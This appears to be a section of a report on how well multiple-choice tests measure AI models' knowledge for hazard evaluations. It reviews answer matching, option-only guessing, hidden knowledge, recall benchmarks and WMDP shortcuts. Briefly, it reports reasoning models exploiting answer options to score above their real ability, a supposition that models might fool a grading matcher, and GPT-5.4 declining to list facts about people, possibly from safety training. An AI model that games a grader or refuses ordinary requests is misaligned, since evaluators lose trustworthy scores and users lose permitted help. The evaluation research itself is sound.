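Breuer and colleagues give a lower average correlation from Rodriguez's synthesis, 0.67, which is not corrected for measurement error. Random error in two tests lowers the correlation between them even when they measure exactly the same thing. The tests in Sam and colleagues' experiment, for example, had reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.73, where 1 would mean no random error. Two tests with these reliabilities would have an expected correlation of at most √(0.69 × 0.73), or 0.71. If they correlated at 0.67, error-free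 versions would correlate at about 0.94. The high figures are evidence that the formats measure much the same thing in students, but two real exams would still rank some students differently.

Results from large school tests are similar. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) compared the formats in international tests of reading and mathematics. In the German samples, the two formats' correlations with pupils' grades differed by no more than 0.02. They concluded that examiners could choose between the formats on other grounds, such as cost.

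Two sets of scores can correlate strongly and still differ widely, because correlation doesn't depend on the level of either set. Adding 20 points to every student's score in one set, or halving every gap between students, leaves the correlation unchanged. The invented students below choose the right option 42.7% of the time when they can't produce the answer, which is the average rate that Sam and colleagues found.

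| Student | Score without options | Score with five options |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 66% |
| Ben | 55% | 74% |
| Chloe | 70% | 83% |

The correlation between the two columns is perfect, so a university could use either test to choose the best student. With a pass mark of 60%, however, all three students pass the multiple-choice test and only Chloe passes the written one. A deployment gate, like a pass mark, compares one model's score with a fixed threshold, so a format that ranks models perfectly can still lead to the wrong decision.

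An evaluator could adjust the threshold score to allow for the multiple-choice format, but would need to know by how much. Mee and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.64 between how hard a question was with answer options and how hard it was without them. Removing the options barely changed the difficulty of some questions, but made four that were already fairly hard very hard. The right adjustment for one set of questions may therefore be wrong for another. It may also be wrong for another kind of test-taker. This is a particular concern with models, because differences in size and training make them vary far more than medical students do.

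### Choosing an answer without the question

Researchers can test whether the options contain clues to the answer by hiding the question. In 2024 Nishant Balepur and two colleagues found that language models still scored above chance on established benchmarks when tested this way, possibly because they worked out the missing question from the options. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple set of rules could score almost 80% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with four options per question, without reading the questions. Picking the odd one out was enough to answer many questions correctly. The TruthfulQA team responded with a new version that had only one wrong option per question.

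Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much information such clues contain. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on questions not seen in training. The last column of the table shows its scores after the correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Score from blind guessing | Score from options alone | After correction |
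|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, new version | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

An evaluator who relied on the correction would conclude that this model knew a third of the answers on MMLU-Pro, although it had not seen any of the questions.

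Adding options does not necessarily help. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, using a language model to write the extra ones. This cut the blind-guessing score from 25% to 10%, but the score from options alone rose slightly, perhaps because machine-written distractors differ from real answers in ways that a model can learn. Cleaning a benchmark can also fail. GoldenSwag uses a selection of questions from an older benchmark, HellaSwag, to reduce such problems. It did reduce them for models without special training, but Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%).

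These experiments show that the options contain clues, but not that models rely on them in an ordinary exam. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can also see the question may not need or use the clues. However, one trained model's score gives only a minimum for how much information the options contain, since a better model might find more. Hazard exams can also contain clues, as WMDP does in the length of its options.

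### Answer matching

The simplest way to remove such clues is to remove the options, but this makes grading difficult because a right answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues propose *answer matching*. The model answers the question without seeing the options. A second model, given the question, then judges whether that answer means the same as a reference answer, which can be the correct option from the original exam.

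A matcher only has to compare a model's answer with a reference answer, whereas the common practice of asking a second model to judge the answer without a reference requires knowledge of the subject.

To compare methods, they needed a measure of agreement with the truth that allows for chance. They used Scott's π, which has the same form as the correction for guessing:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

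A π of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers first used competition mathematics, where a program can check written answers by fixed rules. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and compared each method's grades with the program's.

| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3, a large model | 0.98 |
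| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In 85% of its errors, ordinary multiple-choice scoring gave the model credit for an answer the model could not produce. Cloze scores, from a method that does not show the model the options together, were almost unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem. One likely reason is that cloze scoring leaves no room for the model to reason before answering.

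Total scores can be misleading. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, very close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model had got right (π = 0.43).

Chandak and colleagues then tested questions with answers in words, taken from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two people graded the written answers of four leading models, often with the help of web searches. The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even a matcher with four billion parameters came close. Multiple-choice scoring and judges without reference answers agreed with the human graders much less. Since the human graders and the matchers used the same reference answers, this result does not show whether those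 answers were correct.

Changing the format also altered the ranking of 17 models. Some open models, including a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that commercial developers tune their models for conversation, where users don't supply answer options. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20%, and the best models reached only 60%.

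Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal with *Chronologic*, a benchmark that tests how well models can answer as a writer from 1831 to 1930 would have. One of their models, Talkie, was trained only on old texts. On knowledge and inference questions, Talkie scored 44% and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B scored 38% when the test compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answers provided. When the models had to write their answers, Talkie scored 20% and a version of Qwen tuned to follow instructions scored 50%. Part of this reversal may come from the tuning, but an instruction-tuned Talkie scored only 23%.

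These results suggest that the close agreement between formats in students does not reliably hold for models. A student who recognizes more answers than others can usually also produce more, but a model that recognizes more answers than another may not, because developers train models on different material and for different uses.

### Reasoning models and the options

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can use the options in that reasoning. Suppose a question asks for x in 3x + 7 = 22 and offers 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model can solve the equation, or it can try each number until one works. The second approach is legitimate in an exam, but someone who has only the equation can't use it.

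In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared question formats for 25 open models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to answer without any. To allow for luck, the researchers applied the correction for guessing in reverse, multiplying each score without options by 0.75 and adding 0.25. This gives the score a model would get on four-option questions if it guessed whenever it didn't know. After this adjustment, reasoning models generally still did better with the options, and most of the best ones had a larger remaining gap than any non-reasoning model. Some smaller models did worse with the options, apparently because difficult distractors misled them.

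Of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, only about 23% had the innocent explanation that the model worked out an answer, found that it wasn't on the list, and picked the nearest option.

Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. On four-option questions, this statement was the right answer a quarter of the time, so a model that always chose it would do no better than chance. Models first worked out an answer without seeing these options, and could then reason again with the options in view. Most models scored 10 to 20 points lower than under the same procedure with the ordinary options. When the true answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the statement only 58% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong option. When the true answer was present,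 it avoided the statement 94% of the time, so the statement was not simply a tempting wrong answer.

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options as long as the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. An evaluator can keep automatic grading and remove much of the problem by asking for an answer first, then showing the options and requiring an immediate choice. This is hard with a model that always reasons before it responds. The results come from questions whose written answers a program could check, mostly numbers and short expressions. Trying out the options may help more with those questions than with questions about facts.

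Underwood and colleagues found a related effect in stronger and more recent models. They took low-scoring answers that each model had written and asked the same model to choose between its own answer and an authentic one from the period. The reasoning models all chose the authentic answer between 71% and 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Because of this result, Underwood and colleagues decided against multiple choice for their benchmark. They note that research from 2024 had found models to be better at generating text than at understanding it, and suggest that reasoning may have changed this. Writing in a historical style may also be unusually hard to do and easy to criticize.

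### Finding the chosen answer

Answer options can make models look more capable than they are, but multiple-choice scores can also be too low. When a model reasons in writing before it chooses, the tester has to find its choice in the text. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) compares three ways of doing this with human annotators' readings, using eight models with one to eight billion parameters. The first method searches the text for set phrases such as "The answer is". The second uses a language model trained to extract answers. The third ignores the text and takes the letter with the highest probability, as in lettered scoring.

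When the prompt required a fixed answer format, searching for phrases had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.98 with the annotators. When the prompt asked the models to reason first, this fell to 0.84, and the better of two extraction models reached 0.90. Agreement among the annotators was 0.97. Taking the most probable letter gave 0.94 under the fixed format but 0.75 when the models could answer freely. Lettered scoring therefore sometimes records a different letter from the one a model would choose in its own words.

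Some responses contain no clear answer. A model may argue for option C but then choose A, or give the letter of one option with the text of another. It may also refuse, or reach its length limit before it finishes.

These errors can distort comparisons. When Molfese and colleagues searched for phrases to find the answers on a corrected version of MMLU, the eight models averaged 57.7% under the fixed format and 57.6% after reasoning, so reasoning appeared to make no difference. When they used a model to extract the answers instead, the averages were 58.0% and 60.3%. Fixing the format makes answers easier to find but can prevent the reasoning that improves them. Larger models may follow formats more reliably, so the errors could be smaller for the models that hazard evaluations usually test.

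### Costs, repairs and graders

Multiple choice has stayed popular for good reasons. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* (2022) lists low development costs, automatic scoring and simple instructions among its advantages, and notes that it avoids the disagreements between graders found in many other formats. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, clinicians took 24.5 hours to mark the written answers, at a cost of about £2,655, even with software that let them mark an answer in 1.25 seconds. Written questions also take longer to answer, so fewer fit in an exam of fixed length. Mee and colleagues' students needed 105 seconds per written question and 83 seconds per question with options.

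Multiple choice has lost most of its cost advantage for testing models. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more, and sometimes less, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options. The models often tried to solve the problem first, then checked the options one by one if their answer wasn't listed. Multiple choice is still easier to reproduce, because its scoring need not depend on a second model that a company might change or withdraw. Using open models that anyone can download reduces this concern, and Chandak and colleagues got very similar rankings from three different matchers.

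Evaluators can also repair a multiple-choice test by writing distractors that match the right answer in length and style, dropping questions that a model can answer from the options alone, or sometimes replacing the right answer with "none of the above". Chandak and colleagues' results on GoldenSwag are a reason to check such repairs with a trained model as well as by prompting. A repaired test can give fewer clues, but the test-taker still sees the answer.

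Generative tests also have problems. Many multiple-choice questions make little sense without their options, such as those that ask which of the following is true. Mee and colleagues excluded 29% of their questions because they were ambiguous. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of theirs, and the remainder were skewed toward science and mathematics, where questions more often have a single correct answer. Converting an exam can therefore change what it covers, and an evaluator who compares the full multiple-choice exam with its convertible part is comparing different questions as well as different formats.

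Partial answers are also hard to grade by matching. If the question is where Oasis played its first gig, "a club in Manchester" is true but less specific than "the Boardwalk". A model could also name three clubs, one of which the grader might accept. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could fool a matcher this way. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, since a model that does well only with the matcher would raise suspicion. Matching is also unreliable when a question has several correct answers and the reference gives only one.

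How reliably a model can grade answers depends on the task. When Chandak and colleagues compared model judges with human graders, more than 80% of the errors that leading models made without a reference answer were wrong answers that they accepted as right. In a hazard test, such errors would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Underwood and colleagues had a judge model compare each answer with an authentic one. For simpler questions, they used a single pass-or-fail comparison, and the judge's average rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing answers were both below 5%. For questions with many acceptable answers, they compared each response with several good and bad examples and gave partial credit. When two models' scores on this scale differed by 10 points, there was a 55% chance that a human reader would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. Their judges were versions of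 Anthropic's Claude, and they said they would need to validate a different judge before testing Anthropic's models, because of possible bias.

### Multiple-response questions

A *multiple-response question* gives several options, and any number of them can be correct. For example, the correct answer to "Which of these cities are national capitals: Canberra, Sydney, Ottawa, Toronto?" is Canberra and Ottawa. The Virology Capabilities Test, a biology exam for models, uses this format.

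The first advantage of asking for every correct option is that guessing rarely works. With four options, each of which may be correct or incorrect, there are 2⁴, or 16, possible responses, so a blind guess is right about 6.3% of the time. With five options, this falls to 3.1%. Guessing works more often if the question states how many options are correct. Choosing two out of five leaves only ten possible responses, so a blind guess is right 10% of the time.

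Multiple-response questions limit the use of elimination because they require a decision about every option. When a question has four options and only one right answer, someone who is sure that Canberra is a capital can ignore the other options, and someone who is sure that three options are wrong can choose the fourth without knowing anything about it.

The same partial information scores much lower when a person must judge each option separately and get every judgment right than when they only have to choose the best option. In signal detection theory, a person with a sensitivity of 1 would choose correctly among four options about 55% of the time. Judging each option separately with a halfway criterion, the same person would get only 69% of the judgments right, and the chance of getting all four right would be 0.69⁴, or about 23%.

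Asking test-takers to select every correct option makes a high score harder to reach without solid knowledge, but it also makes a low score harder to interpret. Someone who judges three of four options correctly and is wrong about the last gets nothing under all-or-nothing scoring. Evaluators can give credit for each correct judgment, but then blind guessing earns half of the marks on average. The format also brings back bias, because a cautious test-taker selects fewer options than a bold one with the same knowledge.

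Chandak and colleagues had a model judge each option separately, which they regard as essentially the same task as answering questions with several correct options. Their results are the closest evidence on whether such multiple-response questions predict what a model can write. In their mathematics experiment, the separate judgments agreed with the model's written performance better than ordinary multiple choice did (0.43 against 0.26), but far less well than answer matching did. However, their model saw one option at a time, whereas a model taking a multiple-response exam usually sees all the options together and can still compare their wording.

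## Answers that models have stored but do not produce

A model can choose the right answer to a four-option question and still fail to write it when no options are given. This happens because the right answer only has to be more probable than three others in the four-option question, but has to be more probable than anything else the model could write when it writes freely.

In the invented Oasis example, cloze scoring credits the model with the Boardwalk, which has a probability of 2%, but greedy decoding would normally produce the more famous club, which wasn't listed and has a probability of 30%.

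In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1%, "Volvo" 1.2%, and "Stellantis", another car company, almost zero. Cloze scoring would mark the model correct if the options were Volvo, Stellantis and two equally unlikely companies, but wrong if BMW replaced one of the unlikely companies. The score therefore depends partly on whether the test-writer includes the model's most probable mistake.

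This account fits cloze scoring best. In lettered scoring, the model receives the options before it computes any probabilities, so the options also act as cues. An answer that the model would almost never write may become its most probable choice once the answer appears in the prompt.

### Repeated sampling

An improbable answer can still turn up if a user asks many times. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is

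1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers call this measure *pass@k*. It rises quickly for an answer with a probability of 2%, but slowly for much rarer ones:

| Probability of the right answer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A user who asked a model 100 times where Oasis first played would probably see the correct answer, the Boardwalk, at least once. But on average the Boardwalk would appear twice and a famous club 30 times, so the user would have to recognize the right answer rather than take the most frequent one.

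Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. Greedy decoding was right 21% of the time on average, and taking the most frequent of the 1,000 answers was right 22% of the time. A judge who always picked a right answer when there was one would have scored 44%. Some of the extra right answers were probably lucky guesses, but a user who could recognize them would still benefit.

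When a model is sampled repeatedly, the user, rather than the model, has to recognize the correct answer. An expert who can check a list of candidates therefore gains more from repeated sampling than a novice does, unless the answer is easy to test, as computer code often is.

### Hidden knowledge

For the other 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues asked whether the models still had information about the right answer that they did not express, and called this *hidden knowledge*.

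They first needed a measure of knowledge that did not depend on a single response. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher score. This share is the chance of choosing correctly in a two-option question made from a random pair, so the measure defines knowledge as a kind of recognition.

The result depends on which of three scores is used. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer. The second is the probability that the model responds "True" when given the answer and asked whether it is correct. Both use only the model's output probabilities. The third comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it processes the question and answer to estimate whether the answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on other questions.

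The three sources gave these scores for the Volvo B58 question:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 98.0% | 46.5% |
| Volvo (right) | 1.2% | 92.6% | 8.0% |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.1% | 98.0% | 6.5% |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 24.5% | 2.8% |
| BMW (wrong) | 76.1% | 94.1% | 2.4% |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.2% |
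| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. With a cue (middle column), the model was nearly certain to accept "Volvo Buses", which it had almost no chance of writing without one. The same was true of one of the wrong answers.

In all three models and for all four kinds of question, checking an answer revealed more knowledge than writing one, and the probe revealed still more. On average, the probe's measure of knowledge was 40% higher than the best measure from output probabilities. This gap varied by model and was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

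When a model never produced a right answer, the researchers added one by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe then ranked it above every wrong answer the model had written. The probe was trained on right answers that the models gave readily, which makes it less likely that the added answer stood out only because it was the one answer the model had not written.

Even 1,000 failed attempts do not prove that a model lacks information about a fact. But in these cases the researchers supplied the right answer, and the model's internal activity only helped to confirm it. This knowledge would be of little use to someone who wasn't already considering the right answer. Using it also requires access to the model's internals and a trained probe, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

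### Stored facts and recalled facts

Developers of the strongest models rarely give outsiders access to their internals. Calderon and colleagues therefore tried to separate storage from retrieval using only what models write. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten tasks for each of its 2,150 facts:

- Two tasks supply the opening of a Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer appears. In one, the model continues the text. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished sentence.
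- Four tasks ask about the fact without the passage. Two follow the order of the article (where did Oasis first play?) and two reverse it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). In each direction, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is more conversational.
- Four tasks are multiple-choice versions of those four questions.

Each model answered every question eight times, and it passed a task if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counts as *encoded* if the model passes either of the two tasks that include the passage. It counts as *known* if the model passes all four open questions without the passage. *Thinking* is any intermediate computation before the answer, such as written reasoning. Calderon and colleagues tested encoding without thinking, and knowledge both with and without it.

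The table shows results for four of the 13 models and excludes facts whose questions had no gradable answers. The rows don't quite add up to 100% because models occasionally worked out a fact that they had failed to supply when given the passage.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 11% | 15% | 72% |
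| GPT-5 | 3% | 12% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 19% | 12% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 19% | 21% | 44% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. Larger models differed from smaller ones mainly in encoding more of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, and failures of recall made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

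Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact but all four to know it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), despite doing equally well on every task. Real results are not independent. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two wordings in any of 104 comparisons, so a model that passes with one wording probably tends to pass with the other.

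A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions. GPT-5 passed both of them for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. It could supply the remaining 17% or so from the passage, but not reliably from a question in the same direction, so there is still a gap, though a smaller one than in the overall figures.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, but only slightly less likely to be encoded. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Page views are an imperfect guide to how often a fact appears in training text, but the specialist details in hazard exams are probably more like the rare facts. Those are the facts for which scores differ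 most between questions with strong cues and bare questions.

### Storage or strong cueing

The encoding test counts a fact as stored if the model can finish the passage, but the passage might make the answer easy to guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model select facts for which the passage allowed only one answer but did not make it obvious. The results suggest that this worked fairly well. The smallest Gemma model, given the same passages, failed on 85% of the facts. Thinking also helped models recall far more of the encoded facts than of the others, which would be surprising if models had passed the test just by guessing.

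Underwood and colleagues ran a related check while building Chronologic, their benchmark of historical writing. They removed 60 proper names from passages of about 100 words in little-known old books and asked four models to fill the gaps. The models got none right in 240 attempts, so a passage of this length is not enough for a model to work out a name it hasn't learned. However, the researchers had chosen names that nobody could infer, and some WikiProfile answers, such as dates and locations, may be easier to narrow down.

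A stronger objection is that the passage is probably the same text the model learned from. Under the encoding specificity principle, cues from the original learning context work best. A model could also continue a familiar paragraph word for word without having the fact in a form it could use elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues found that models can hold a fact in one question format and not in another, which gives this concern some empirical support.

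The test is best understood as cued recall with a very strong cue. It shows that the answer is available under favorable conditions, but not that a prompt would elicit it in other settings. The cue also has little practical value, because someone who had the passage would normally also have the next few words, which contain the answer.

### The reversal curse

In 2024 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer the question "What is B?". They called this the *reversal curse*. Models might learn a fact in only one direction, or they might learn the connection but be able to retrieve it in only one direction.

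Calderon and colleagues compared direct and reversed questions in both open and multiple-choice form. Without options, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. GPT-5, for example, recalled 74% of encoded facts on reversed questions and 82.9% on direct ones. With options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The pattern remained when the researchers included facts that were not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

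Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall rather than missing knowledge. Their results do show that models recognize the answers to reversed questions more easily than they produce them, but this could also be because the listed options let the model use a fact in the direction it learned. Suppose a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk and lists Oasis among four bands. The model can go from each band to its first venue, so it can choose Oasis without having learned a connection from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

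Under either explanation, a model can get credit on a multiple-choice exam for answers that a user could not get by asking. This matters because people with a goal often ask in the opposite order from reference texts. An encyclopedia usually names a plant and then gives its properties, such as flowering in deep shade, but a gardener with a dark corner knows the property and needs the name. A model might fail to suggest a particular plant even though it would confirm, if asked, that the plant flowers in deep shade.

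### Thinking as an aid to recall

Thinking before answering corrects many of these failures. In models trained to do this, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with at most 20% of facts that were not encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two.

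It is not obvious why thinking should help a model answer a question such as where a band first played, since there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues found that when models trained to think did so, their answers to a given question became more consistently correct. They therefore rejected the explanation that thinking helps these models by making their answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often.

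In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps models answer factual questions. They used three models that can answer with reasoning on or off, and two sets of 1,000 questions. Reasoning improved pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in k attempts, throughout, up to the limit of 100 attempts, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, which suggests that the gain came mainly from better recall rather than from breaking problems into parts.

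They then ran experiments on one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found two causes. One is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This text contains no information, but it raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less. Very long repetitions made performance worse, and no length fully matched real reasoning.

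The other cause is that the model generates its own cues. One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers extracted related facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave the answer away, and added the rest to the prompt with reasoning off. This restored most of the improvement in pass@k. Meaningless text of similar length helped much less, and with it the model named the seventh king of Nepal instead of the tenth.

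The related facts that a model lists resemble the category names that cued Tulving and Pearlstone's students, but the model has to produce them itself and can get them wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. When all of them were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on one set of questions and 71.1% on the other. When at least one was false, these figures fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Part of the difference probably arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared responses to the same question.

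A hazard test with thinking turned off, or a generative test that demands an immediate answer, will therefore underestimate what users can get from a model that normally thinks. Thinking does not recover every stored answer, however. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts in WikiProfile.

### Free recall

All of these results come from specific questions. Far fewer researchers have measured free recall.

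In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) introduced a benchmark called BeQu. It prompts a model to list every fact it can about a named subject, as short statements, rather than to answer a specific question such as a person's date of birth. The subjects are 10,000 randomly selected Wikipedia topics. For each one, the researchers assembled reference facts from the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. They measured *precision*, the share of a model's statements that the reference documents support, and *recall*, the share of the reference facts that the model's statements cover. "Coverage" is a clearer name for recall here, because the score depends on the contents of the reference documents as well as on the model's memory.

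They tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects. No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts:

| Model | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.4% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.9% | 82.7% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 95% or more of facts that leading models encoded in WikiProfile, because the two benchmarks use different facts. WikiProfile takes a few carefully chosen facts from the opening of an article, while BeQu counts whatever appears in a collection of web pages, including details that few people would think worth mentioning. BeQu's figures also depend on the size of that collection. Giordano and Razniewski estimated that 20 documents held only 55% of the information in 50, so a larger collection would add many more facts for a model to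 cover.

Coverage can also be low because a model declines to answer. The prompt told models to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects and covered 17.2% of the reference facts. At high effort, it returned an empty list for 15 subjects and covered 30.6% of the facts, though its precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. The model presumably learned nothing new between the two runs. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, twice as many as in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suggest this may be a side effect of safety training.

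Asking for more facts also raised GPT-5.4's coverage from 20.7% to 27.4%, again with a loss of precision. A free-recall score therefore depends on bias as well as knowledge, as a recognition score can. An evaluator who gets few facts from one open request has learned little about what the model could provide.

Models that are more willing to answer also make more errors. Giordano and Razniewski included 100 subjects that did not exist. GPT-5.4 described 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout described 91. A novice who relies on a model's free recall would have to separate true statements from false ones without knowing the subject.

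These limits change from one model to the next. In an earlier experiment with a different grader, Giordano and Razniewski tested OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5. A combined score for coverage and precision rose from 0.19 to 0.51, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 fell well below the trend, mostly because they covered less. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether models generate better than they recognize

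Most of this evidence suggests that models recognize answers more easily than they produce them, but some earlier research suggested the opposite. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by West and colleagues, proposed that a model's ability to create impressive work, unlike a person's, may not depend on a matching ability to understand it. Experiments with text and images supported this overall, though the results varied by task and medium. By contrast, the reasoning models that Underwood and colleagues tested could usually recognize that their own answers were weak.

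The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because West and colleagues compared models with people and Underwood and colleagues did not. A model may understand less than a person who writes equally well, yet choosing between two answers may still be easier for it than writing a good one. Underwood and colleagues' test also made recognition fairly easy, because it compared genuine writing from the period only with answers that had scored below half marks.

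Reasoning may have shifted the balance toward recognition, as Underwood and colleagues suggest. A model that reasons can examine a passage for faults before it chooses, and they found that strong reasoning models could often explain what made their own writing look like an imitation. But models can be better at recognition than production even without reasoning. The small models in Gekhman and colleagues' 2025 experiments on hidden knowledge did not reason before answering, yet they were better at checking facts than at writing them.

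The kind of task probably explains more. A request for a short story has countless acceptable responses. Each is extremely improbable, but together they can make up most of what a model might write, so a model can succeed without being a good judge of stories. A question about where Oasis first played has one acceptable answer, perhaps with a few wordings, and a model could name any other club in Manchester instead. Most hazard exam questions are of this narrow kind, so a model's fluency is a poor guide to whether it can supply the answer.

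## What each test shows when knowledge is removed or damaged

When two tests of the same model disagree, it is hard to tell which is misleading, because nobody knows exactly what the model has learned. Researchers can get around this by changing the model themselves. They can keep a subject out of its training text, train a finished model to suppress the subject, or delete part of the model so that it takes less computing power to run. This gives them a reason, independent of the tests, to expect the model to have less knowledge or be less able to use it, and they can compare how far each score falls.

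### Shortcuts in WMDP's biology questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with and without biology text related to weapons. They planned to compare the models on the biology part of WMDP, but first checked how well a test-taker could score without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%. The correction for guessing lowers this only to 28%.

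O'Brien and colleagues then gave three open models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. They set the 405 aside as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a "robust" version of the test.

The 405 questions left out of the robust version did measure some knowledge. The model trained on everything scored 73% on them, and a model trained without the weapons-related text scored 49%, a drop of 24 points. On the robust questions the drop was only 9 points, from 43% to 35%. If the 405 questions had depended only on features such as length, removing the biology text should have made little difference. Many of the options are complete statements about biology, and a model that knows the subject may recognize the true one without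 seeing the question. The robust version may still contain some clues, because it kept questions that only two of the three models could guess.

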